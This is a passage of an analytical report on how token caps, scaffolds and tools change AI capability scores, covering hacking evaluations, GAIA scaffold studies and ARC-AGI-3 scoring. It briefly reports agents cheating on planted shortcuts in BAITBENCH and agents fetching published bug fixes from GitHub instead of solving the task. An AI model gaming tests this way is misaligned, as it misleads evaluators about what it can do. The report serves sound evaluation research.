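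The results are less clear than this conclusion suggests. GPT-5.5 gained more on defence than on attack. Opus 4.8 gained far more on attack, but it had little room to improve on defence because it had already earned 91.3% of the points at the lower cap. For Opus 4.8, the larger budget closed 42% of the gap to a perfect score on attack and 30% on defence. For GPT-5.5, it closed 31% and 27%. Only DeepSeek v4 Flash shows a sharp contrast, at 43% on attack and zero on defence.

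Kassianik and colleagues also doubled DeepSeek's spending cap on the defensive questions to $4.20. The score rose by 0.9 points, with a 95% interval from −4.9 to 6.9. The test also limited each attempt to 250 messages. That limit stopped 8 of 93 attempts at the lower cap and 14 at the higher one, so in some attempts the model couldn't use the extra money.

Another problem is that the defensive questions have been public since 2017. Given the questions without the logs, GPT-5.5 still earned 55% of the points and Opus 4.8 earned 50%. A model that has memorised an answer needs hardly any budget to give it, so the defensive curve is flatter than it would be for a new break-in. Kassianik and colleagues recommend checking for memorisation before treating the scores as a measure of investigative skill. There may well be a real difference between attack and defence, but these results are weak evidence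 for it.

The study gives better evidence on whether to count actions or money. DeepSeek averaged 145 tool calls per attempt on Cybench, compared with 24 for Opus 4.8 and 21 for GPT-5.5. Most models stopped improving after about 50 calls, while DeepSeek was still solving challenges after 800. A cap of 50 calls would therefore lower DeepSeek's score much more than Opus 4.8's. A cap of $0.80 instead puts DeepSeek 20 points ahead, because its calls are cheap. An attacker paying for a model cares about the total cost rather than the number of calls, unless each call risks detection.

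A tester cannot easily convert a cap on turns into a cap on tokens. Published tests on SWE-Bench Pro allow between 50 and 250 turns, which McFadyen and colleagues estimate use 473,000 and 16 million tokens respectively. Token use grows about 34-fold when the number of turns grows fivefold, probably because the scaffold sends back a longer history at each turn.

### Why a curve goes flat

A flat curve can mean that the model has reached the limit of its ability. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped making progress on The Last Ones at a low level, and McFadyen and colleagues think that it simply lacked the ability to go further. (The later version of Mythos Preview also levelled off, but near the top of the range, where runs that have finished can't gain any more steps.)

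A low score can also come from the protocol. Claude Fable 5 scored zero on Cybench because it refused all 117 attempts, and no budget would have changed that. Refusals are easy to spot, but the cause is harder to identify when the model works on the task, stops improving and leaves tokens unspent.

In the SWE-Bench Pro runs with feedback, models solved 68.7% of attempts. The rule against repeated answers ended another 31.0%, and only 0.3% ran out of tokens. Raising the token cap could hardly have helped, because almost none of the failed runs had reached it. The flat curve shows that the models ran out of new answers under this scaffold, not that they needed more than 30 million tokens.

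McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt at each task with ten separate attempts that together had the same token budget. They counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded.

| Benchmark | One long attempt | Ten shorter attempts |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% |

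HealthBench had the flattest curve, yet fresh starts raised the score by 28 points, so the models could evidently produce better answers than they reached by continuing a single session. Part of the gain may come from noise in the scores, which a language model assigned. McFadyen and colleagues argue that the errors cancel out on average, but taking the best of ten scores favours those that are too high by chance. Humanity's Last Exam doesn't have this problem, because the grader accepted only one of 2,186 wrong answers in a check against two stronger models. The 19-point gain there is real, though a user would still have to recognise the right answer among the ten.

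On SWE-Bench Pro, fresh starts added less than three points. Because the two ways of spending the tokens gave about the same result, it's more likely that these models were close to the limit of what they could do, at least with this scaffold.

If an older model's curve is flat while a newer model's keeps rising under the same protocol, the protocol can't fully explain the flat curve. On FrontierMath, for example, the two oldest models that McFadyen and colleagues tested levelled off early, while the later ones generally kept improving. This is evidence of the older models' limits but not proof, because the protocol might still suit the newer models better.

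Scores can also start rising again after a plateau. If half the tasks in a set need about a million tokens and the rest need at least 40 million, scores will level off somewhere above one million and stay flat until 40 million. A tester who stopped at 20 million would see a plateau and miss half the tasks the model can complete. In a dangerous capability evaluation, a plateau justifies stopping only if the tester has also checked how the failed runs ended and tried using the budget differently.

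### Fixed caps and model generations

Testers often keep the same cap for years so that they can compare new models with old ones on equal terms. But if newer models make better use of large budgets, a low cap hides much of the progress.

An old model might succeed 20% of the time with one million tokens and gain two percentage points each time the budget doubles, while a new model starts at 24% and gains six. With a cap of one million tokens, the new model leads by four points, so a tester who always used that cap would report a minor improvement. At 64 million tokens, after six doublings, the old model reaches 32% and the new one 60%, a lead of 28 points.

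McFadyen and colleagues examined how newer models had improved, counting a task as within a model's reach if the model solved it in at least two attempts. With The Last Ones excluded, newer models could reach more tasks on all six benchmarks. On the hacking tasks, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, these gains were significantly larger on harder tasks. Newer models also solved the tasks within their reach more reliably on every benchmark except HealthBench, but used significantly fewer tokens per solved task on only four of the six.

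A low token cap still shows some progress, because newer models often start to succeed at smaller budgets, but it is worst at showing progress on long tasks. The Decoder reports AISI's finding that, across 289 software and hacking tasks, the number of tokens an agent needs rises with the time a human expert needs, following a power law. A token cap is therefore also a rough cap on task length. If a task takes 20 million tokens, an older and a newer model will both score zero under a cap of 2.5 million, even if the newer one can do the task every time with enough tokens.

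AISI caps models at 2.5 million tokens when it measures their cyber time horizons, defined here as the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. In February 2026, it estimated that the horizon under this cap had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, compared with its November 2025 estimate of every eight months. Recent models benefit most from higher limits, so the trend at large budgets is probably faster still.

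AISI can't measure that trend with its current tasks, because without the cap the models succeed too often. Finding a model's horizon requires tasks long enough for it to start failing, but the longest in the set takes an expert 12 hours. Even with the cap, Mythos Preview solved all six tasks longer than eight hours on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and on the sixth once AISI removed the cap.

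The cap has thus kept an ageing set of tasks usable by making them harder. That's a reasonable way to extend a trend line for a while, but nobody should use capped results to argue that a model is below a danger threshold. Mythos Preview's results suggest that the method is becoming less effective anyway, and the lasting remedy is longer and harder tests, such as Zero Energy.

Testers can give a new model a high budget and still compare it with older ones. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations at matched budgets over a wide range, and their way of building the curves avoids separate runs for each budget. If a tester runs a new model once with a cap of 50 million tokens and records how many tokens it had used at each success, the same runs also give its score at 2.5 million, provided that the model didn't know the cap. The tester can then compare that score with the older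 models' results and use the score at 50 million in the risk assessment.

A tester can't extend an older model's curve beyond the cap without running the model again, and the developer may have withdrawn it. The cap is also often unknown. Of 61 published sources that McFadyen and colleagues checked for these benchmarks, 42 didn't report a token limit and 57 didn't report a turn limit, so readers can't tell what budgets produced the scores.

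## How far scaffolds and tools change results

A larger budget lets a model work longer, but the scaffold determines what the model reads before it acts, how many options it considers and which tools it can call in each turn. A tester with a poor scaffold can therefore under-elicit a model at any budget. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Recent comparisons of the same model under different scaffolds have found differences ranging from almost zero to 28 percentage points.

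### Three scaffolds step by step

The simplest common scaffold is ReAct, short for "reasoning and acting". The model reasons in writing before it acts, and the scaffold then runs each command and returns the output, as in the loop described earlier. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.agent*, part of the manual for the institute's testing software, describes a version that repeats this loop until the model submits an answer.

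The loop lets the model respond to results, which it can't do alone. In the password example, M tries a login and, when the server rejects it, moves on to the next. But nothing checks a command before it runs, so M can also lock an account by guessing too often.

Before every action, METR's scaffold Triframe calls the model once for advice on strategy, then several times in parallel to propose actions, and then several more times to compare the proposals. It carries out only the highest-rated action. The same model fills every role, so Triframe adds no knowledge, but it gives the model several chances to think of a good action and a chance to reject a bad one.

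Suppose a task takes 20 actions, and each has a 5% chance of being a fatal mistake. The model avoids all such mistakes in 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36% of runs. If rating the proposals halves the risk to 2.5% per action, the figure rises to 0.975²⁰ ≈ 60%. If the model could undo its mistakes, a plain loop would do nearly as well as Triframe, which uses more compute because each action takes several calls to the model.

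In a planner-executor scaffold, the model writes a single plan without tools, and a fresh session then carries it out with tools. The executor starts with a list of steps and a short record, which helps a model that tends to drift off task. However, the planner has not seen the environment. If the plan relies on finding a password in a configuration file when it is in an email, the executor has to detect the error and abandon the plan.

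### The GAIA study

Starace compared three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants that involve web research, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace preregistered the design and predictions, then ran five models on 53 Level 1 questions and 86 harder Level 2 questions. Each model attempted every question three times with each scaffold.

The three scaffolds were ReAct, a planner-executor, and Planner-Actor-Rater. In Planner-Actor-Rater, a planner suggests next steps, an actor carries them out with tools, and a rater either accepts the answer or sends the work back for a new plan. Starace first called this scaffold "triframe-style" but renamed it because it differs substantially from METR's Triframe. Its rater judges answers, whereas Triframe's raters judge actions before they happen.

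The table gives the share of correct answers at Level 2, leaving out runs that a software fault had broken.

| Model | ReAct | Planner-Actor-Rater | Planner-executor | Largest gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 83.7% | 82.4% | 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 74.4% | 71.0% | 22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 50.7% | 24.5% | 26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% | 17 |
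| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% | 6 |

Starace had predicted that more capable models would have smaller gaps. Among the Claude models, this held at Level 1, where the gap fell from 25 points for Haiku, the weakest, to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus, the strongest. It failed at Level 2, where Opus had the largest gap. GPT-5.5 depended little on the scaffold at either level, with gaps of 4 and 6 points.

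The 28-point figure depends on how one counts the unfinished runs. Of 6,255 planned runs, 5,907 finished. Most of the others stopped because Anthropic's servers returned an error code that the client software didn't recognise. This fault affected only Claude models using the two scaffolds that had a planner. With Planner-Actor-Rater, Opus lost 43 of its 258 Level 2 runs to it. Opus's gain from using Planner-Actor-Rater instead of ReAct is 14 points if all 43 count as failures and 31 if all count as successes.

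The table leaves the runs out, which is equivalent to assuming that they would have succeeded as often as the rest. That is probably too generous, because the fault arose after the scaffold had removed older web addresses from a session's record to save space. This happens mainly in long sessions, which are likely to involve the harder questions.

A more serious flaw is that the scaffolds had different tools. ReAct kept the standard version's tools, including a web browser that the model had to operate page by page. Planner-Actor-Rater and the planner-executor had a web search tool and a text editor instead. Any comparison with ReAct therefore mixes the effect of the loop with the effect of the tools, as Starace acknowledges. At Level 2, ReAct averaged 22 tool calls per attempt, compared with 8.8 for Planner-Actor-Rater and 6.4 for the planner-executor. Having to browse instead of search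 may explain part of the difference.

The cleaner comparison is between the two scaffolds with identical tools, which differ at Level 2 by 26 points for Haiku, 11 for Gemini, 4 for GPT-5.5, 3.5 for Sonnet and 1 for Opus. Within the Claude family, stronger models therefore depended less on the scaffold once the tools were equal, much as Starace had predicted. This interpretation was made after seeing the data, covers only two scaffolds, and fits Gemini poorly. But it suggests that Opus's 28-point gain came mainly from better tools or from having a written plan at all, since both scaffolds that helped it had those.

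Haiku's 26 points are better evidence that the loop itself can affect results. Haiku did worst with the planner-executor at both levels, possibly because that scaffold had no check on the final answer, whereas the rater could send back a wrong or badly formatted one.

### METR's comparison with commercial scaffolds

METR's February 2026 comparison found much smaller differences. It tested Opus 4.5 in ReAct and Claude Code, and GPT-5 in Triframe and Codex. Codex is a simple loop like ReAct but has a more sophisticated tool for editing files. Claude Code can also start helper agents to search code or plan the next steps. Both give the model much longer instructions than METR's scaffolds, including advice to keep a to-do list on long tasks. Each maker has tuned its scaffold to its own models.

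Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resampled results reported earlier, which is a tie. A shortage of tokens doesn't explain the tie, because quadrupling Claude Code's budget to 32 million tokens barely helped. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5% of samples, which suggests a real disadvantage but isn't statistically significant by the usual standard.

The transcripts show that extra structure can also hurt performance. In one run, Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan in Claude Code but didn't identify its solution as poor until the last step. It then submitted the solution instead of starting again. In another task with a limited number of queries, it used most of them through an automated script that didn't print the results.

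In an earlier test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR measured a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes with its own scaffold and estimated less than an hour with Codex. The two sets of tasks weren't identical, so the size of the difference is uncertain. METR suspected that OpenAI had designed Codex around slightly different workflows.

GAIA scores are percentages and METR's results are task lengths, but METR's test gives a rough way to convert between them. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max succeeded half the time on tasks that take people 2 hours 42 minutes and 80% of the time on tasks of about 30 minutes, so a 30-point difference in success rate corresponds to about a fivefold difference in task length. If Claude Code had helped Opus 4.5 as much as the planner scaffolds seemed to help Opus 4.7 on GAIA, Opus 4.5's time horizon would have grown roughly fivefold. METR would very likely have noticed an increase that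 large, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the disagreement.

### Why the two studies differ

Tools probably account for much of the difference between the METR and GAIA results. METR's tasks are mainly about software, and a model with a command line can write most of the tools it lacks. A model answering GAIA questions can't build itself a search engine, so the choice between searching and browsing matters more.

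Starace also ran every model with its reasoning mode off to limit costs. A separate planning step gives such a model a chance to think before it acts, but a reasoning model already does this, so it should gain less from a planner. METR built Triframe for o1-preview, an early reasoning model, and considers it suited to reasoning models in general. But neither study compared the same scaffolds with reasoning on and off, so the size of this effect is unknown.

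The commercial scaffolds were also at a disadvantage in METR's test because nobody was checking in on the work. METR thinks small changes, such as telling the model not to give up early, could moderately improve the scaffolds. That would increase the differences METR found for Opus 4.5, though probably not to nearly the size of those on GAIA.

Switching scaffolds can change results no more than rerunning the same scaffold does. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold whose only tool is a command line. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs and other problems in software projects, and repeated many runs unchanged. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching scaffolds changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same as rerunning one scaffold. On 447 other tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent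 differed by an average of 0.2 points across four models, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to 1.2.

This control matters most for small studies. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that the choice of scaffold moved GPT-4o's score by up to 27 points on a customer-service benchmark, and that ReAct was the worst scaffold for all three models tested. But the study used only 15 tasks, so 27 points is a difference of four tasks, and chance could shift a score by about two tasks. Liu and Han calculate that even with 45 tasks, a comparison would detect a true difference of a dozen points only about half the time.

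Other work on software also finds that scaffolds have a small effect on average. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), the task explained 32% of the variation in success, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) reports differences of at most 8 points between scaffolds, but a 40-fold difference in token cost. The scaffold may therefore affect the cost of an attack far more than its chance of success, at least for an attacker with plenty of money. Under a tight token budget, the expensive scaffold would also fail more often.

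The effect also varies by benchmark. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, estimated how well different scaffolds agree on the ranking of models, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The estimates ranged from 0.15 on one benchmark to 0.85 on another. They also found that adding more tasks can't make a ranking reliable if it is based on too few scaffolds. A finding about scaffolds on GAIA or on METR's tasks may therefore not hold on other benchmarks.

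Even when scaffolds differ little on average, the choice of scaffold can matter a lot for the particular model a tester has to judge. In Liu and Han's study, OpenCode trailed the other two scaffolds by 8 to 9 points with one Qwen model but led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points with a DeepSeek model. The Qwen deficit coincided with responses that reached a length limit and that OpenCode did not continue. METR would call that a spurious failure and fix it before the final test. Liu and Han also cite a comparison in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one.

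Large effects like these mostly come from something the model needed and didn't get. OpenAI's scores on ARC-AGI-3 likewise tripled after the company restored the reasoning that the official scaffold had discarded. Testers should look for missing tools, cut-off replies and lost memory before they spend weeks improving the loop. They should also run at least one other scaffold, as Starace recommends, and repeat the first one to tell a real difference from chance.

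### Screen and mouse or commands

A tool can change a result even when the loop stays the same. The clearest case is the choice between the graphical interface a person would use and commands or a programming interface. A screen agent receives screenshots and replies with clicks and keystrokes. *API Agents vs. GUI Agents* (2025) explains that an agent with a programming interface can often finish in one function call what takes a screen agent a series of menus, clicks and typing. Restricting a model to the screen therefore imposes a human-like limit that uses up an action budget faster.

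Early in 2025, models did much worse when limited to a screen, keyboard and mouse. In *Programming with Pixels*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2025) gave five models 300 software tasks inside a code editor. With only that interface, the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 10.2%. When it could also read and edit files and run commands directly, it scored 46.8%. In the category that included hacking challenges and theorem proving, its score rose from 5% to 43.3%. The models often clicked in the wrong place or typed into the wrong box. They also had only 20 steps per task, which made the slow interface a greater handicap.

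A tester who let Claude use only the screen would have concluded that it could hardly do these tasks, and would have missed what an attacker could get it to do with a command line.

In 2026 the comparison with graphical interfaces no longer favours command-line interfaces so clearly. *GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three models with both interfaces on 440 desktop tasks in 18 applications, using the same goals, starting conditions and automatic checks.

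| Model | Tasks completed by screen | Tasks completed by command |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 24.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.9% | 24.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.1% | 25.2% |

The best command-line result, 48.2%, came from GPT-5.5, which Zhou and colleagues did not test on the screen.

These figures don't show that models now find screens easier than commands, because the command-line agents were restricted. They had to use a ready-made set of commands for each application, which could satisfy only 37.6% of the checks, and Zhou and colleagues told them not to write their own programs for the task or edit the files directly. Adding missing commands raised the best command-line score from 48.2% to 69.3%. The researchers used the automatic checks to find out what was missing, so they treat the higher figure as an upper bound. An intruder with a real command line wouldn't have to follow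 the rule against writing programs, so the lower figure is weak evidence of what such an intruder could do.

Aggarwal and Welleck (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, avoided this problem by offering the same operations through both interfaces. They used the same Gemini model for each comparison, on four kinds of task that involved navigating 3D scenes or marking objects in scenes and videos. With the screen, the model scored 1.3 and 1.4 points higher on two kinds of task, and 4.0 and 1.2 points lower on the other two. Aggarwal and Welleck expect capable agents to do equally well with either interface, although one may be more efficient.

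A current model may lose little by working through a screen instead of a command line when both allow the same operations, but it can do much worse if the interface leaves out an operation it needs. A dangerous capability evaluation should normally offer both interfaces, because an attacker can use whichever works. A screen-only test makes sense when the target can only be operated through a screen, such as a control panel without a command line.

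More access can also spoil a test. When Liu and Han first let their agents use the web, the agents fetched the published fix for the bug from GitHub in 71% of the trials with DeepSeek and Qwen models. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut the agents off from the internet. A real attacker may look up a known exploit, so a hacking test might need internet access to be realistic. But a tester who wants to know whether a model can find a new flaw has to make sure it didn't download the answer.

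### Scaffolds built for one kind of task

Older results show larger gains from scaffolds than the recent software studies do. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified with a simple scaffold. The best public scaffold known to use that model scored 62.2%. Pimpale and colleagues called these the low- and high-elicitation estimates and made separate forecasts from each.

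The 29-point difference reflects more than the loop. The best scaffolds typically gave the model more tools or computing power, and many had knowledge of the benchmark built in. For SWE-bench Verified, that included separate prompts for isolating the bug, writing test cases and trying again. This kind of help might be useless on another task, but it is still relevant to danger because someone who wants to break into one kind of system can write a scaffold for exactly that, like the one that helped GPT-4 Turbo so much with buffer overflows.

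Newer models may need less help from scaffolds on software tasks. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of scaffold design, collects published scores on these tasks. GPT-4o ranged from 23.2% to 38.8% depending on the scaffold, while Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged from 73.2% to 77.6%. The Claude range is narrower even though it combines two versions of the model, which should widen it. A likely reason is that developers now train models to plan, test and retry, which scaffolds used to make them do.

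Most of these comparisons concern ordinary software work, so their results may not apply to hacking. If a model has had years of training on repairing bugs but little on attacking industrial equipment, a specialist's scaffold might still help it a lot with those attacks. Testers who rely on a general scaffold should try a specialised one on at least the attacks that worry them most.

### Safety scores

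Scaffolds could also change how safely a model behaves, not only what it can do. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models, both directly and in three scaffolds, and scored 60,112 answers. The four benchmarks covered bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. ReAct and a multi-agent scaffold each lowered the average safety score by only 0.8 points.

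The third scaffold, called map-reduce, lowered it by 7.3 points. It splits a question into parts, gives them to separate copies of the model and combines their replies. This process usually dropped the multiple-choice options, so the copies answered what looked like an open question. In a separate experiment on matched questions, Gringras found that switching between multiple-choice and open answers moved scores by about 5 to 20 points on most of the benchmarks.

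When the question format stayed the same, scaffolding made almost no difference. Gringras tried a scaffold that gave three copies of the model the whole question and then combined their answers. On multiple-choice questions it scored 772 out of 1,100, the same as asking the model directly. On open questions it scored 837, compared with 843 for asking directly. The two formats also used different scoring methods, so the gap between them reflects measurement more than how safe the models are.

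The average effects are again small, but the effects on some individual models are large. On the same sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Gringras therefore argues for testing safety in each configuration that people will use.

These benchmarks require only answers, not actions, so a scaffold has little to add. *BAITBENCH* (2026) comes closer to agents' real work by planting optional shortcuts in machine learning tasks and recording how often agents cheat. Moving GPT-5.4 from its own scaffold to OpenCode raised its cheating rate from 50.9% to 58.0%, while the same move lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 71.1% to 67.0%. Neither change was statistically significant, but with about 100 matched runs per model, the comparison could easily have missed a difference of several percentage points.

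## ARC-AGI-3: one benchmark scored under two interfaces

Most comparisons between scaffolds change several things at once. The GAIA study, for example, gave its scaffolds different tools. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation published a comparison that changed little except what the model could remember. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra played the same set of unfamiliar puzzle games through two scaffolds, and its best score was 62.7% with one and 99.9% with the other. The benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, doesn't test a dangerous capability. But ARC Prize had also tested people on the games, so we can check how closely each scaffold matched the conditions people played under.

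### The games and the people who played them

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 turn-based games built by ARC Prize. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The games contain no letters, numbers or recognisable objects, and ARC Prize tried to make each one unlike the others and unlike existing video games. The first level of each game is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned. ARC Prize tested the later levels with up to a million random moves to make sure a player couldn't pass them by luck.

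ARC Prize has published 25 of the games. It keeps 55 "semi-private" games for testing commercial models and another 55 for a competition.

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes tests on 458 members of the public in San Francisco. Each person played any given game only once, so the results measure how people learn a new game. Most games were tried by about ten people each, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level.

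This is what ARC Prize means when it says that humans can solve 100% of the games. But individual players finished the whole game in 145 of the 342 recorded attempts at the public games, or 42%. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of 14 finished another, BP35.

### Why only moves count

Since the benchmark counts moves and not reasoning, a model can reason for an hour before each move without losing points. The game also doesn't advance until the model moves, so the dispute over AlphaStar's speed doesn't arise here. The scoring makes experience scarce, because a player learns the rules mainly by trying things, and each try uses a move.

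*ARC-AGI-3* gives two main reasons for this choice. Counting moves penalises a system that tries everything until something works, and a move means the same for a person and a machine, unlike computing time. Reasoning still costs money. Astra's best run cost about $342 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game before bonuses.

To score a level, ARC Prize compares the model's number of actions, a, with a human baseline, h. The baseline is the median among the people who completed that level, and if their number is even, ARC Prize uses the slower of the two middle players. For instance, if four people finish in 20, 25, 40 and 60 actions, h is 40. The level score is

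S = min(1.15, (h/a)²).

With a baseline of 10 actions, the scores are as follows:

| Actions taken | Level score |
|---|---|
| 9 or fewer | 115% |
| 10 | 100% |
| 12 | 69% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 4% |
| 100 | 1% |

The formula above follows the current documentation, which caps a level score at 1.15. The April 2026 version of the paper gives the same cap in words, but its formula applies the cap before squaring, which would allow scores up to 1.32. At launch in March, the cap was 1.0 and the baseline was the second-best player. ARC Prize changed both in April, partly because one unlucky early choice could spoil a good player's score.

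Each level is weighted by its number, so later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the last is worth 5/15 of the total and the first 1/15. A model that matches the baseline on the first four levels and takes twice as many actions as the baseline on the fifth scores (10 + 5 × 0.25)/15 = 75%. If it never finishes the fifth, it can't score more than 10/15, or 66.7%, however efficiently it played the others.

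A game score can't exceed 100%, but extra credit on one level can make up for a weaker result on another. A model that earns the maximum on the first four levels can use about 20% more actions than the baseline on the fifth and still get 100%. ARC Prize describes a perfect score as matching or beating the baseline on every level, but a perfect score has not strictly required this since the April change.

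Because the score squares the ratio of the baseline's actions to the model's, a model that finished every level of every game with three times the baseline's actions would score only 11%. Someone testing for dangerous capabilities would want to know both the score and the share of levels completed, since an attacker might not mind the extra actions.

Official runs cut a model off at five times the human baseline, so the 100-action example in the table can't occur in one. ARC Prize calls the effect on scores negligible because a level finished at the cut-off would earn only 4%. That is true of the level where the model stops, but the levels come in a fixed order. A model that is too slow to understand the second level never reaches the later ones, which count for more and which it might have played well.

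The pseudonymous critic momom2 correctly objects that the baseline ignores everyone who failed the level, so 100% is not the average person's score. OpenAI estimates from the published recordings that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. A model that scores 100% has therefore matched typical successful players, and one that scores 50% may be about as good as the average person who tried.

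### ARC Prize's case against special scaffolds

ARC Prize wants its official leaderboard to measure how well a model handles a problem that nobody prepared it for. It therefore excludes scaffolds designed with knowledge of particular games or for ARC-AGI-3 in general, because a high score achieved with that help measures the designer's work. To show how far such help can go, it released a scaffold that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, similarly argues in The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* that a general intelligence should manage the games without special preparation because ordinary people do.

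In the official test, the model gets a short prompt telling it to win the game, but no tools. Its whole reply carries over to the next turn, so it can leave notes for itself.

ARC Prize also supported the policy with an experiment. It hired researchers to build general scaffolds using only three of the public games, then tested the scaffolds on the full public set. With a scaffold from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game TR87 but stayed at 0% on another game, BP35. ARC Prize concluded that the model could perceive the grid and use the controls well enough, since it could win with the right strategy. It also concluded that success with an engineered scaffold doesn't carry over to unseen games.

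The first conclusion is well supported, but the second is not. TR87 was not one of the three games the researchers worked with, so the 97.1% score was itself on a game they had apparently not seen. BP35 may just be the harder game, since 12 of 14 people failed to finish it, compared with six of 12 for TR87. The Duke scaffold's design also casts some doubt on the second conclusion. The scaffold let the model run Python code to search the record of its own earlier moves, which helps with memory on any game but supplies no knowledge of the rules.

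General help is hard to distinguish from special help in practice. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) compared a general coding agent with one organised specifically for ARC-AGI-3. The special version scored higher, even though it supplied no extra rules or solutions. Having a script restart failed levels, instead of leaving that decision to the model, recovered roughly 34% to 60% of the difference.

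ARC Prize lists results from other people's scaffolds separately, in its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. By the end of July 2026, three agents there had scored between 99% and 100% on the public games. These scores are self-reported, and the agents' builders could study the games in advance, so they are weak evidence of how the agents would perform on unfamiliar games. Memory and tools also don't guarantee success. On the same leaderboard, OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent that ARC Prize adapted and allowed to use both, scored 5.2%.

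### From below 1% to 99.9%

When ARC Prize launched the benchmark in March 2026, no leading model scored above 1%. The best result in the paper is 0.5%, for Opus 4.6. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.43% and 0.18%.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recordings to find out why. The models often noticed what a single move did but didn't turn it into a general rule. They mistook the games for familiar ones such as Tetris. Sometimes they passed a level but didn't use what should have helped them on the next one. ARC Prize attributed all of this to weaknesses in the models' reasoning.

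In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. Two weeks later, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. However, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), there was time to test the model at only one level of reasoning effort, which controls how much a model reasons before it answers.

OpenAI then investigated the low score of its model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and traced it to the two memory restrictions described earlier. It changed the scaffold to keep the model's private reasoning and to summarise old moves instead of dropping them. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. It also finished all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first.

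So when ARC Prize tested Astra in September, it used two scaffolds. The standard one lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write in its replies. The other, called the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and uses context compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results for the semi-private games:

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard scaffold | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard scaffold (rounded) | Cost, Provider Adapter (rounded) |
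|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

Reasoning effort hardly affected scores with the Provider Adapter but affected them greatly with the standard scaffold, so the gap between the two grew from 36 points at maximum effort to 80 at low effort. The standard scaffold discards earlier reasoning, and the model can probably make up for part of that loss only by doing a lot of new reasoning on each move. This fits ARC Prize's finding that, where both scaffolds solved a game at the same effort, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens overall and were about 3.7 times faster.

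Oddly, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning effort as with low effort under the standard scaffold. ARC Prize doesn't explain this. Without private reasoning, the model may have done more of its working in its visible replies, which the scaffold kept. Chance could also play a part, because ARC Prize's policy is to use a single run for each score. But chance is a poor explanation for the difference between the two scaffolds, which is large at all six settings.

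With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected even a successful AI to need much more exploration than a person. It now thinks that once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do.

Press coverage often compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that those scores came from different scaffolds and that the proper comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%. That is still a very large improvement in two months. The mistake is easy to make because ARC Prize's *Results* lists both models in one column without naming the scaffold. The same column shows GPT-6.2 at 100% and Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% in November, so scores on the benchmark no longer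 separate the best models.

### A minimal interface is not a human-like one

ARC Prize tried to treat people and models alike. It gave both the same short prompt and list of available moves and told neither that this was an ARC test. It describes the information they received as identical.

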